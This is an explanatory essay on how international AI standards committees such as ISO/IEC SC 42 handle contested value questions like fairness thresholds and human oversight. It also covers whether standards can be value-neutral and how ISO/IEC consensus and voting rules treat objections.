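# How Consensus Standards Bodies Handle Contested Value Questions About AI Behaviour

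## What standards bodies do and which value questions reach them

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing, describing or managing something. Some standards specify safety tests for care robots, and others define the vocabulary that robotics engineers share. Since 2017 the international bodies that write standards have also been working on artificial intelligence (AI), including subjects on which people disagree for moral or political reasons, such as fairness and human control. These bodies work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues and does not require unanimity. A committee can therefore publish a text about fairness even if its members disagree about what fairness is.

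### What a standard is and why companies follow one

A standard is usually defined as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, aimed at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, quote the same wording from BS 0, the British "standard for standards". The need for consensus and approval separates a standard from a company's own policy and from a benchmark that researchers devise and adopt informally. Because the definition includes guidelines as well as rules, it covers both strict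 requirements and advice.

ISO's drafting guidance reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions, and has drafters give information in the present tense. A company must meet every applicable requirement before it can claim conformity. For example, a standard for software that screens job applicants might include the sentence "the developer shall record the selection rate of each group". A developer who keeps no such record does not conform. If the sentence used "should" instead, the same developer could skip the record and still claim conformity. "Selection rates often differ between groups" gives information and imposes no requirement. KAN (2015), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, urged committees to choose these verbs carefully, because a careless choice gives users of the standard unintended room for interpretation.

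ISO and IEC require the most agreement for International Standards, less for Technical Specifications and the least for Technical Reports, which only provide information.

Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or regulation requires it, but companies often do, mostly for commercial reasons. BS 0 acknowledges that third parties can make a standard "a commercial necessity", for instance by writing it into a contract. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) lists further pressures: a court may treat a standard as the measure of reasonable behaviour, so that compliance protects a company against liability; public buyers may insist on it; and customers may read it as a sign of quality. Auditors also sell certification of a company's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, and since July 2025 they have had a standard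 of their own, ISO/IEC 42006. A legally voluntary standard can therefore be hard to refuse for a small supplier whose largest customer wants to see the certificate.

### The bodies

The central committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and IEC created in 2017 as a subcommittee of their joint committee for information technology standards. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab of the United States as chair until the end of 2027. The members are countries. Each participating country has one vote, while observing countries follow the work. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observing members and six published standards. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observing members, 40 published documents and 61 active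 projects as of September 2025, with more than 800 experts at work on them. Working groups draft the standards. The working group on trustworthiness, which has an Irish convenor, handles most of the contested subjects, including bias and human oversight.

At the Beijing meeting, SC 42's members resolved to include societal concerns in the programme of work. The 2025 plan lists "ethical and societal considerations" among the "emerging non-technical requirements" that standards writers now face. Under the plan, the committee translates business, regulatory, policy and ethical needs into technical requirements. An engineer can test a technical requirement, but somebody must first decide which of several ethical views it will reflect.

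The IEEE Standards Association is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association whose participants are individuals and companies rather than countries. Its 7000 series grew out of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, and Winfield and Studley counted six published standards in the series by 2023. The standard IEEE 7000 describes a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, while others cover transparency, data privacy and the effects of a system on human well-being. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that IEEE's AI standards sometimes compete with those of ISO and IEC and sometimes complement them, and judged that IEEE was moving faster on some aspects. IEEE communicates with ISO and IEC through its liaison status at SC 42.

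Each country votes in SC 42 through a national body, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Under the national body, a mirror committee follows the international committee's work and forms the country's comments and vote. ISO reminds national bodies of their commitment to organise this input "taking into account all relevant interests at national level". When an employers' federation and a trade union in one country disagree over workplace AI, they may settle or suppress the disagreement at home, and the other countries see a single national position. Some interest groups also participate directly. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation are liaison organisations of SC 42, so they can see documents and comment but cannot vote.

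Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run together. Some of its standards are meant to become harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. JTC 21 builds on existing international work. CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements to coordinate with ISO and IEC, and SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021. SC 42, JTC 21 and a third committee, at IEC, are due to vote jointly on a series of specifications on AI and functional safety.

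### How a value question gets into a technical text

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that value judgements in AI are hard to separate from technical details. Its example is the term "representative" dataset, in which "representative" may refer to a mathematical, legal or moral property. Older standards seldom raised this difficulty so sharply. The institute contrasts AI with children's car seats. The US federal standard for the seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes, but everyone wants the child to survive the crash, and engineers know how to measure whether the seat helps.

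Hiring software shows how the separation fails. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 50 of the men and 35 of the women. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. The women's rate is only 70 per cent of the men's, so the tool looks discriminatory. The vendor replies that every applicant faced the same test and pass mark. Both sides accept the numbers but disagree over whether fairness concerns the results or the rules, and more data will not settle that. "Fair" is a contestable term in the sense that people who agree on the facts still dispute how it applies because their values differ. The four-fifths rule is also evidence that an authority can set a numerical threshold for such a term if it is willing to choose one.

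If someone asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller is fatal, the user may be a nurse, a worried parent or a person thinking of suicide. A refusal may protect the suicidal person, but it fails the nurse and the parent. The question of when a chatbot should refuse reaches standards committees through testing. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) records a proposal, then under discussion, for a standard on exploratory testing of large language models, or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Testers cannot count the failures until someone has specified what the model should refuse. Developers have tended to supply that rule themselves. In 2023, for example, OpenAI described "jailbreaks" of its GPT-4 model as ways to obtain content that violates the company's usage guidelines.

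The last case concerns how far a system may act without a person. A bank's fraud detector can block a suspicious payment at once, or it can flag the payment and wait for a clerk. Blocking at once may stop more fraud but also leave more honest customers unable to pay. How much fraud a bank should tolerate so that a person can decide is a question of what people are owed. In April 2024, SC 42 published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It has a separate project, ISO/IEC 42105, for guidance on human oversight.

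### Resolving, deferring and hiding

A committee resolves a disagreement when it takes a position in the text. It defers the disagreement when it openly leaves the choice to a later edition or to someone else, such as the company or a regulator. It hides the disagreement when it makes the choice or leaves it open without saying so. Four invented clauses for the hiring tool show the difference.

| Clause | Who decides what is fair | Result |
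|---|---|---|
| "Each group's selection rate shall be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate." | The committee, in the text | Resolved |
| "The organisation shall choose a measure of fairness and record its reasons." | The company, openly | Deferred |
| "The tool shall treat applicants fairly", with no definition of "fairly" | Whoever happens to apply the clause | Hidden |
| "The tool shall reach an overall accuracy of 90 per cent", with no mention of groups | The committee, without notice | Hidden |

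The last row is the easiest to miss because the clause looks purely technical. Overall accuracy pools mistakes about all applicants, so if one group makes up a twentieth of the applicants, the tool can be wrong about every member of that group and still pass. The committee has decided, perhaps without noticing, that errors concentrated on a small group are acceptable.

To tell which of these has happened, a reader can check whether the standard gives a definition or threshold for the contestable term. If it does, and a "shall" makes it binding, the committee has resolved the question. If it uses "should", the committee has stated a preference and let users depart from it. If there is no definition or threshold, but a clause tells somebody to make the choice, the committee has deferred the question. If there is no such clause either, the disagreement is hidden. This doesn't imply that the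 committee meant to hide it, since it may have left a word undefined because everyone in the room thought it was clear. One document can also treat different questions differently. For example, a committee may resolve that a company must test for bias but defer the question of which bias counts.

Published summaries show that some SC 42 documents openly leave decisions to others. SC 42's description of ISO/IEC 5259-3, a standard on managing data quality, states that it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". The committee's 2025 report on beneficial AI describes benefits "as perceived by their stakeholders", which leaves the stakeholders to judge what counts as a benefit. Other cases can't be settled without the full text. For example, the title of SC 42's specification on the treatment of "unwanted bias" doesn't show whether the document establishes who decides which bias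 is unwanted.

### What the public can see

Evidence about the committees' disagreements comes from the published standards and their free previews, the committees' business plans and resolutions, reports by national bodies, and interviews with participants. Access to the published standards is limited because most cost money, often hundreds of pounds according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. SC 42 has asked for its basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, to be free.

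SC 42's working papers are closed to the public, and ISO marks them "user account required" on the committee's page. The 2016 edition of ISO's *Policy on communication of committee work to external parties* bars participants from sharing working documents, minutes or any content from drafts. Participants may say whether a ballot succeeded but not how other countries voted, though each national body may disclose its own vote. Individual experts may voice personal opinions if they neither convey nor criticise the views of others, which limits what they can say in interviews. The policy also requires committees to store all their records on ISO's platform and never delete them, so a full account of each dispute may exist in records the public cannot see.

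Resolutions are public but terse. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), which the Indian national body has put online, includes a general note that all resolutions passed unanimously unless marked otherwise. One resolution, which launched a second ballot on a proposed specification for lightweight AI systems, is marked "Objections: United States", with no reason given. Another changed the scope of the human oversight project. The committee called the change a clarification but printed only the new wording, so a reader cannot tell what it clarified or whether anyone had wanted something else.

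Business plans are more detailed, but SC 42 writes them to report progress to its parent committee. They list difficulties with workload, outreach and coordination but describe no disputes over content. They also contain slips. For example, the 2024 plan gives the number of participating members as 40 on one page and 45 on another.

Most of what stays hidden is how members arrived at the text, including the definitions they proposed and dropped, the comments an editor rejected, and which country gave way and what it received in return. An outsider can see that a published standard does not define "fair", but only the participants can say whether the cause was a failed compromise, a lack of time or an oversight, and ISO limits what they may say.

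## Whether a specification of trustworthy behaviour can be value-neutral

Many people who write AI standards consider their work technical and would leave moral questions to parliaments, courts or companies. Their critics reply that no standard is neutral. The two sides often mean different things by "neutral", which can describe a standard's wording, its treatment of rival opinions or its consequences.

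ISO's official "neutrality principle" is about who checks conformity to a standard. ISO tells committees that a standard must not express a preference between the manufacturer, the buyer and an independent body, all of which should be able to apply it. The latest edition of ISO/IEC 17007 (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps this sense, and its second principle is "neutrality towards parties performing conformity assessment activities". A committee could therefore follow the rule and still fill a standard with moral judgements.

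### Three claims of neutrality

Neutral content means that a standard only describes, measures or counts, and contains no value judgements. Neutrality between parties is a more modest aim that allows value judgements as long as the text favours no party's values over another's. Neutral effects means that people share the benefits and burdens equally when companies follow the standard.

A standard can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a rule that every job applicant shall finish an online test in 30 minutes contains no moral word, yet it is harder on an applicant with dyslexia. This does not prove that the rule's writers favoured anyone, but it does show that a rule can avoid moral words and still affect people unequally. A rule that interviewers shall not humiliate applicants rests on a value judgement, but it gives no party an advantage because nobody defends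 humiliating applicants.

### The case for neutrality

In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Hallensleben (2025), writing as chair of JTC 21, gives the European account, in which legislators set high-level objectives and standards offer technical solutions for meeting them. Committees usually wait until research in a new field is fairly mature and stable, so that they can record the state of the art rather than invent it. On this account, legislators first make the value judgements in the law, and engineers then look for ways to implement them.

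Hallensleben concedes that standardisation is not democratic. He bases its legitimacy on consensus, which he describes as close to unanimity, and on the committee officers' duty to bring in every group that a standard affects. If both conditions hold, a text that seriously offends one party's values should not be approved. In practice, he adds, some large companies employ full-time standards experts, while academics and civil society groups may struggle to pay for travel.

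Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed members of JTC 21 and found a similar belief. When the committee first discussed standards on ethics, some members objected that the subject was "too normative" and that standards "cannot decide what is good or wrong". Supporters of the proposal thought this was a misunderstanding. They wanted to create an environment in which others could make ethical decisions, not to impose decisions themselves. Both sides assumed that the committee should not make moral choices in a standard.

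An expert quoted in *Governing Through Standards* (Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, 2024) said, "We cannot write into a standard what is good and what is bad." But the expert thought a committee could describe a system's degree of transparency, fairness, privacy or robustness and the methods for measuring them, and that even a global consensus on those was possible. *Governing Through Standards* also cites research that presents value neutrality as "inherent" to standardisation, because standards organisations merely help others to agree.

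This argument has considerable merit. A standard can define how to measure a system's errors without implying how many are acceptable. If a hospital, a regulator and a patients' group all count errors in the same way, they can at least argue about the same figures. It is also reasonable for unelected experts to hesitate before deciding what a society should tolerate. But that hesitation shows only that committees should not make value choices, and a committee that lacks the authority to make one may make it anyway. The organisations' role as facilitators also proves less than it seems to, because an impartially run process can still produce a one-sided result.

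### Words that describe and judge

Committee members can disagree about a word for harmless reasons. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* (July 2026), Tartaro uses a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to identify the disagreements that cause trouble.

A term is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Bias", for example, means a systematic deviation to a statistician but may mean unfair treatment to a lawyer. Standards writers can resolve the ambiguity by stating which meaning they intend.

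A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Two people may read 27°C on the same thermometer and disagree about whether the day is hot, and a better thermometer would not settle the disagreement. A committee can still set a threshold, say at 30°C. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but people won't mind if they have little at stake.

Contestable terms are vague in this way and also express a value judgement. Tartaro's example is "fair", which one person understands as equal treatment and another as giving more help to those who start with less. A committee can define the word for its document here too, but members who lost the argument will still think that some of what meets the definition is unfair, because they disagreed about values and not just about how to use the word.

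Tartaro links contestable terms to what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. To call a man cruel is to say that he makes others suffer and to condemn him for it. "Fair" and "trustworthy" work similarly. If a committee defines a fair hiring tool as one that meets the four-fifths rule, the definition itself is purely descriptive, but choosing to call that ratio "fair" is a value judgement, and buyers of the certified tool will still take the word as praise. Certifying a "selection ratio of 0.8" would be closer to neutral, though fewer companies would want to advertise it.

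Philosophers dispute whether anyone can fully separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. The argument about standards doesn't depend on the answer, because even if the separation is possible, someone still has to choose the description. Tartaro applies the idea of a thick concept a little loosely to words in the EU AI Act such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", which evaluate but describe almost nothing. But these words are certainly contestable, which is all his main argument requires.

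### A definition, a measurement and a procedure

The roboticist Alan Winfield, quoted by Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, holds that "all standards embody a principle or value". This is true even of a standard for screw threads, which reflects a wish for parts to fit together. But nobody disputes that value, so the point proves less than critics of neutrality sometimes suppose. The harder cases are provisions that look just as routine but on which people's interests or values conflict.

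ISO and IEC's 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, as quoted by Gornet, defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders expectations in a verifiable way". The definition appears neutral because it names no moral value, but expectations are a poor guide to whether a system deserves trust, which is what people ordinarily mean by "trustworthy". For example, warehouse workers who have grown used to constant surveillance expect a camera to follow them, and a system that follows them meets that expectation. The definition also can't stay neutral between parties in use. An employer may expect a hiring tool to be cheap and quick, while an applicant expects it to read the whole application. Since the definition doesn't rank these expectations, whoever applies it must, and that will often be the company that built or bought the tool.

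Gornet traces how the word came to have this meaning. The European Commission's expert group on AI had used "trustworthy" for systems that were lawful, ethical and technically robust. She argues that people increasingly reduced the term to the technical part as it passed into the AI Act and the standards. The French title of the ISO and IEC overview uses *fiabilité*, which is much closer to "reliability", and a system can reliably do the wrong thing.

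A measurement method seems a better candidate for neutrality, because it only produces a number for others to judge. Tartaro recounts a legal dispute over four ISO standards that prescribe how a machine smokes a cigarette so that a laboratory can measure the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. EU law caps the measured amounts. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. A smoker's fingers and lips cover some of the holes, but the machine leaves them open. A Dutch foundation for preventing smoking among young people and 14 other associations objected to the method, citing evidence that the machine recorded emissions up to 20 times lower than those of real smoking. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 without examining whether the method was sound.

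A method is accurate only for a particular purpose, so even if the associations were right, the dispute was not only about facts. A machine that treats every cigarette identically may compare brands consistently, whereas a test with the filter holes blocked may come closer to what a smoker inhales. Experiments can establish how well each method serves its purpose, but not whether a committee should serve manufacturers who want comparable results or smokers who want to know what enters their lungs. Once the committee has fixed the purpose, the content of a method can be close to neutral, but its effects may still be very unequal. On the associations' evidence they were, since makers of cigarettes with well-ventilated filters could meet the legal limits while smokers inhaled far more.

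A standard that sets out a procedure comes closest to neutrality between parties. Engineers following IEEE 7000, for example, collect the values of the people a system affects, rank those values and turn them into design requirements. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas point out that the standard recommends no particular ethical values. A religious charity and a secular ministry could both follow it and build different systems. But it still rests on a value judgement, that designers ought to consult those people and account for their own choices. Many readers will share that judgement, but a manager who thinks only the paying customer matters does not.

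The company that runs such a procedure also decides whom to consult, and the work costs money. Gornet criticises the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 because it is written as if every company had separate legal, technical and other teams, which a small start-up cannot afford. Its requirements are the same for all companies but burden small ones more.

Experts with opposed interests may agree on a text that leaves the level of protection open. Gornet heard industry experts ask for risk management standards that would let companies choose their own thresholds. Some civil society experts also wanted standards to leave out thresholds and demand transparency, because they didn't want a standards committee to decide how much harm to people's rights was acceptable. Several academic computer scientists, by contrast, wanted as much technical detail as possible, to close loopholes. A text without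 thresholds might therefore look neutral between industry and civil society but disappoint people who think only precise requirements will bind anyone.

### Choosing an error limit

A threshold is the hardest provision to defend as neutral, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a tool estimates the probability *p* that a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A clinic must choose the probability above which it will perform a biopsy. Let *M* be the harm of leaving a melanoma in place and *B* the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Leaving the mole alone has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and a biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The biopsy is the better choice when

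*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If a missed melanoma is 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the clinic should do a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 1 per cent. If it is only 19 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 5 per cent.

Measuring the tool does not give the ratio of *M* to *B*. Researchers can count the deaths that follow missed diagnoses and the scars that follow biopsies, but somebody must then judge how many scars are as bad as one death. A committee that writes a cut-off of 1 per cent into a standard has made that judgement, even if no member thought of it that way. Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk, which holds that when evidence leaves room for error, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible error would be.

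A defender of neutrality can reply that the committee need not choose the cut-off. It could require the developer to report the missed melanomas and false alarms at every cut-off, and let the clinic decide. The expert who wanted to describe a system's properties without judging them had this in mind, and it works fairly well here because the clinic makes the choice openly. The committee must still judge which errors developers have to report and whether to report them separately for patients with dark skin. This approach also doesn't help a committee that wants the standard to contain a limit.

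Gornet concludes that every threshold is a normative judgement, including the safety limits that people accept without protest. She distinguishes a "filter" threshold, which is a fixed pass mark, from an "olympics" threshold, which demands the best result that current technology allows. An olympics threshold permits whatever harm the best available system still causes, though it can look more neutral because the committee doesn't choose the level itself. A supplier whose tool discriminates could then plead that it had done everything possible, which would not help a person who lost a job because of the tool.

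### Finger paint and melanoma

Tartaro illustrates the problem with the European toy standard EN 71-7, which allows finger paint to contain at most 0.2 per cent of the preservative climbazole. He asks why, if one committee can set that limit, another couldn't require an AI system for diagnosing melanoma to miss fewer than 13.6 per cent of cases. He takes that figure from research on how often melanoma is misdiagnosed.

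Tartaro answers that the limit for paint has a scientific foundation that the limit for melanoma lacks. Toxicologists share methods and a body of accepted literature, which the EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety can use to work out safe levels of climbazole for different products. Nobody has a comparable method for showing that 13.6 per cent is the right limit for protecting patients' health and rights. Setting that limit would also assume that doctors should use AI only where it matches or outperforms people. Tartaro doubts that a committee of parties with different values and interests could agree on such things.

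The limit for paint also involves a value judgement, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. To set such limits, toxicologists commonly take the highest dose at which test animals show no harm and divide it by a safety factor. The usual factor is 100: ten because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and another ten because some humans are more sensitive than others. In an invented example, the harmless dose is 5 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 100 gives 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.5 milligrams a day for a child who weighs 10 kilograms. If the child swallows 250 milligrams of paint a day, the paint may contain 0.2 per cent of the preservative. With a safety factor of 200, the limit would fall to 0.1 per cent, and with a factor of 50 it would rise to 0.4 per cent. Experiments can inform the choice of factor, but how cautious to be with other people's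 children is a value judgement. Whoever sets the limit must also weigh the danger of the preservative against the danger of spoiled paint.

Since both numbers reflect values, agreement on those values better explains why one seems technical and the other doesn't. Parents, regulators and toy makers all want paint that does not poison children, and hardly anyone has a reason to fight for more climbazole. The melanoma limit, by contrast, protects some patients and leaves others worse off, although they all want the same thing. A hospital whose dermatologists miss 8 per cent of melanomas has good reason to reject a tool that misses 13 per cent, even if it meets the limit. In a district without a dermatologist, a tool that misses 20 per cent might save lives, but the limit would keep it out. Patients in the two places could reasonably want different limits.

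The science is also less mature for AI tools than for toxic substances. Toxicologists have long experience of relating doses to harm, but a developer who measures a tool's miss rate in one hospital cannot be sure that it will hold in the next, where the cameras, the patients' skin colour and the stage of the disease may differ. More research would reduce that uncertainty without deciding how much risk to accept. Scientists have studied the effect of alcohol on drivers for decades, yet governments with the same evidence have set different drink-driving limits. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept its limit at 80.

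The limit for finger paint looks neutral because toxicologists and regulators had already settled most of the value question, and few people want to reopen it. The committee that wrote the toy standard could rely on that work. A committee on medical AI has less to rely on, so its members would have to argue about acceptable harm themselves.

Tartaro does not always keep these explanations apart. He writes that standards "currently do not, and arguably cannot" make such value judgements, but also that AI has not yet reached the maturity of older fields. Committees can wait for better science if immaturity is the obstacle, but waiting won't help if people want different things. He also grants that committees may be able to adapt existing methods and thresholds in healthcare and the car industry, where people already understand the risks. Diagnosing melanoma belongs to healthcare, so by his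 own account it is one of the easier cases. He also mentions recruitment, social benefits and the moderation of online speech, which support his argument better because those fields have no settled measure of harm and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also argue that a standard can be used to certify that a product is safe but not that it respects fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and need a judge to establish them. A laboratory can find 0.3 per cent of climbazole in a pot of paint without knowing which child will use it, but whether a hiring tool wronged a particular applicant may depend on the job, the other applicants and what the employer did with the score. This dependence on context is a strong reason to doubt that meeting any threshold could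 prove that a tool respects people's rights. It is a weaker reason to reject thresholds as warning signs, since a judge or an auditor can still use a very unequal selection rate to decide where to look.

### What standards bodies now claim

Standards bodies have a practical reason to overstate how neutral their documents are. Solow-Niederman (2023), in *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, uses examples from the EU, China and the United States to argue that standards are neither objective nor neutral, because the people who write them make normative choices under political and economic pressure. Yet a standard is useful as soft law (rules that influence conduct without legal force) partly because it seems to offer a single best formula for everyone. A government that sees a foreign political compromise in the formula has less reason to adopt it. This argument does not show that any given standard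 is biased, which can be determined only by examining that standard.

The pressures can affect even the purpose of the work. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, observes that policymakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia are shifting their emphasis from preventing harm towards productivity, innovation and beneficial uses. A committee that wants to prevent harm will ask developers to count injuries and wrongful refusals, while one that wants to spread the technology may care more about whether products work together. Both can faithfully record the state of the art, but in different areas of practice.

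A committee might try to stay neutral between parties by relying only on values they all share. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas compare lists of values from the United States, the EU and China and suggest freedom, the rule of law and democracy as a possible minimum, although democracy is not on their American list. Freedom is on all three lists, but the term is contestable and China and the EU do not apply it to the same things, so they may agree only on the word. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas accept that the regions give these values different content and therefore want standards that each region can configure. That would preserve neutrality between regions by leaving the disputed part to each of them.

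On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, took a public position on values by issuing the Seoul Statement at a summit in Seoul. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists their four commitments: to incorporate "socio-technical dimensions" in their standards, to deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, to strengthen an inclusive community of stakeholders, and to cooperate with governments and companies on building skills. In the full text, which ITU reproduces, the bodies add that standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardisation bureau, called standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by".

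The word "neutral" does not occur in the statement, and the three bodies do not formally withdraw any earlier claim. In substance, they give up neutral content, at least as an ideal, because an organisation cannot promise to take account of human rights and work for a "fair" digital future while maintaining that its documents are free of value judgements. They still claim to be neutral between parties. They describe human rights as universal and their own processes as inclusive and consensus-based, which implies that the values in their standards belong to everyone. They come close to admitting that effects can be unequal, since they acknowledge that the benefits and impact of AI depend on context and on how it interacts with people.

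The Seoul Statement's commitment on human rights is also loose. A committee can deepen its understanding of rights without adding a requirement, and the statement contains no deadline, test, or guidance for cases where rights conflict. For example, a filter that deletes abusive messages may protect recipients but restrict senders' freedom of expression. Two committee members could both cite the statement, agree that each of these rights is universal, and still disagree about which messages the filter should delete.

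## How the voting rules deal with an objection

Committee members can cite the same human rights and still disagree about a clause, so they need a procedure for continuing the work. ISO and IEC set one out in their Directives, the rules for all their committees. The new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaces separate rules for the two organisations and a supplement for their joint committee on information technology. ISO (2026) wrote to committees that they must apply it from 5 October 2026, so SC 42 adopted its earlier standards under older rules. The two thresholds for the main vote have not changed, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22 (2023), the sister committee for programming languages, had already reported a ballot that used them.

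Suppose SC 42 is writing a standard for hiring software, and the draft sets an 80 per cent minimum for the ratio between groups' selection rates. One country objects because it holds that fairness concerns the rules, not the results.

### From the proposal to the committee draft

SC 42's participating members vote on whether to start the project before anyone drafts the clause. They have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. A country that votes no must give a justification, or its vote does not count. The secretariat may not judge whether the justification is valid, so "software should not select people for jobs" is enough. The proposal needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and at least five of those in favour must nominate experts. If all 49 participating members in SC 42's 2025 plan voted, it would take 17 no votes to stop the project.

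A working group then writes a working draft. Countries and liaison organisations appoint its experts, but most of them act in a personal capacity, so two experts from the objecting country may disagree about the clause. Experts object in meetings or in written comments, and the project leader and the other experts reply. The group continues until it reaches consensus on a draft. An expert who loses the argument can still persuade their national body to take up the objection.

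The country itself can object when the secretariat sends a committee draft to all participating and observing members, normally for eight weeks. ISO and IEC intend this stage as the main occasion for national comments. Members send written comments rather than votes, and the committee must respond to every comment. After consulting the chair and the project leader, the secretariat proposes to discuss the comments at a meeting, circulate a revised draft or go on to the enquiry vote. A dissatisfied country needs the support of another participating member to force a meeting. The committee may work through several drafts before the chair finds consensus or the members abandon or defer the project. The chair may also skip the committee draft, although ISO and IEC advise against this where it could compromise consensus.

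Delay helps a country that wants no standard. The head office cancels any project that has not reached the final stage of approval after 36 months, and a committee can get only one extension, of up to 12 months. In the third year, members who want a standard may decide to accept one without the 80 per cent clause.

### Who decides that there is consensus

The full definition of consensus, which ISO and IEC take from Guide 2, specifies whose opposition counts. It requires general agreement and no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

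The chair of SC 42 applies this definition, consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position. ANSI runs the secretariat, which nominates the chair. The parent committee, JTC 1, approves the nomination by a two-thirds majority.

Opposition is "sustained" if it is voiced at a minuted meeting, maintained afterwards, and incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. A delegation that sends comments but never attends would have trouble meeting the first condition. The Directives contain no test for a "substantial" issue, so chairs might disagree about whether a dispute over the word "fair" is a drafting matter or the point of the whole standard.

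The committee's leaders also decide, case by case, who the "concerned interests" are. For hiring software, these could be the participating countries or groups such as vendors, employers and job applicants. Suppose the European Trade Union Confederation, which has no vote, opposes the draft. Whether it is an important part of the concerned interests depends on whether the chair is thinking of workers or counting countries. Either reading is possible because the definition refers to interests, while the decision to hold an enquiry vote depends on consensus among the participating members.

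If the leaders find that the opposition is not sustained in this sense, they record it and continue. If it is sustained, they must try in good faith to resolve it. However, ISO and IEC state that sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". The leaders may record it and continue if they judge that a solution would upset the agreement on the rest of the document.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the definition of consensus, because a committee can move on while an important group is still opposed. Without it, though, a single industry could hold up a standard for years by repeating the same objection. But "consensus" may then mean only that the chair thinks the committee has tried hard enough. If the chair doubts whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can be enough.

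### The enquiry vote and the final vote

From the enquiry vote onwards, a count of votes replaces the chair's judgement, so sustained opposition no longer matters in itself. All national bodies, including those outside SC 42, have 12 weeks to vote yes or no or to abstain. A country that finds the draft unacceptable must vote no and explain why in comments "of a technical nature". It cannot vote yes on condition that the committee removes the 80 per cent clause. If its comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager has two weeks to contact the country. If the manager and the country cannot agree, the matter goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees.

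The working group usually goes through the comments, and the secretariat reports to the national bodies on each one. The committee must make every attempt to resolve the negative votes. If the draft has passed and the committee makes technical changes, the chair sends it to a final vote or to another enquiry vote, which is allowed only once. If the draft has passed and the committee makes none, the chair sends it straight to publication. A country in the minority can therefore lose its chance of a final vote because the committee rejected its comments. If the draft has failed, the committee can revise it and try again, publish it as a Technical Specification instead, or cancel the project.

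The final vote lasts six weeks, and by then the committee can no longer change the technical content. The voting form records any comments as "noted for future consideration". A country that still objects can only vote no and hope that enough others do too.

### Counting the votes

The same two tests apply to both votes. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without a technical comment.

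Suppose that 30 participating members vote on the hiring standard and no other country does. If the vote is 22 to 8, 73.3 per cent are in favour, which is more than two-thirds, but the draft fails because 26.7 per cent are against, which is more than a quarter. If one country switches its vote to yes, the result is 23 to 7 and the draft passes. When only participating members vote, the quarter test always decides the result, because a draft with no more than a quarter against it has at least three-quarters in favour and so also passes the two-thirds test.

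| Participating members, for and against | Other countries, for and against | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–8 | none | 73.3% | 26.7% | Fails |
| 23–7 | none | 76.7% | 23.3% | Passes |
| 22–8 | 2–0 | 73.3% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 22–7, one abstention | none | 75.9% | 24.1% | Passes |
| 19–11 | 20–0 | 63.3% | 22.0% | Fails |

Two countries that took no part in the drafting can thus, by voting in favour, pass a text that would have failed at 22 to 8. The two-thirds test limits this effect. At 19 to 11, the draft fails even with 20 more votes in favour from such countries.

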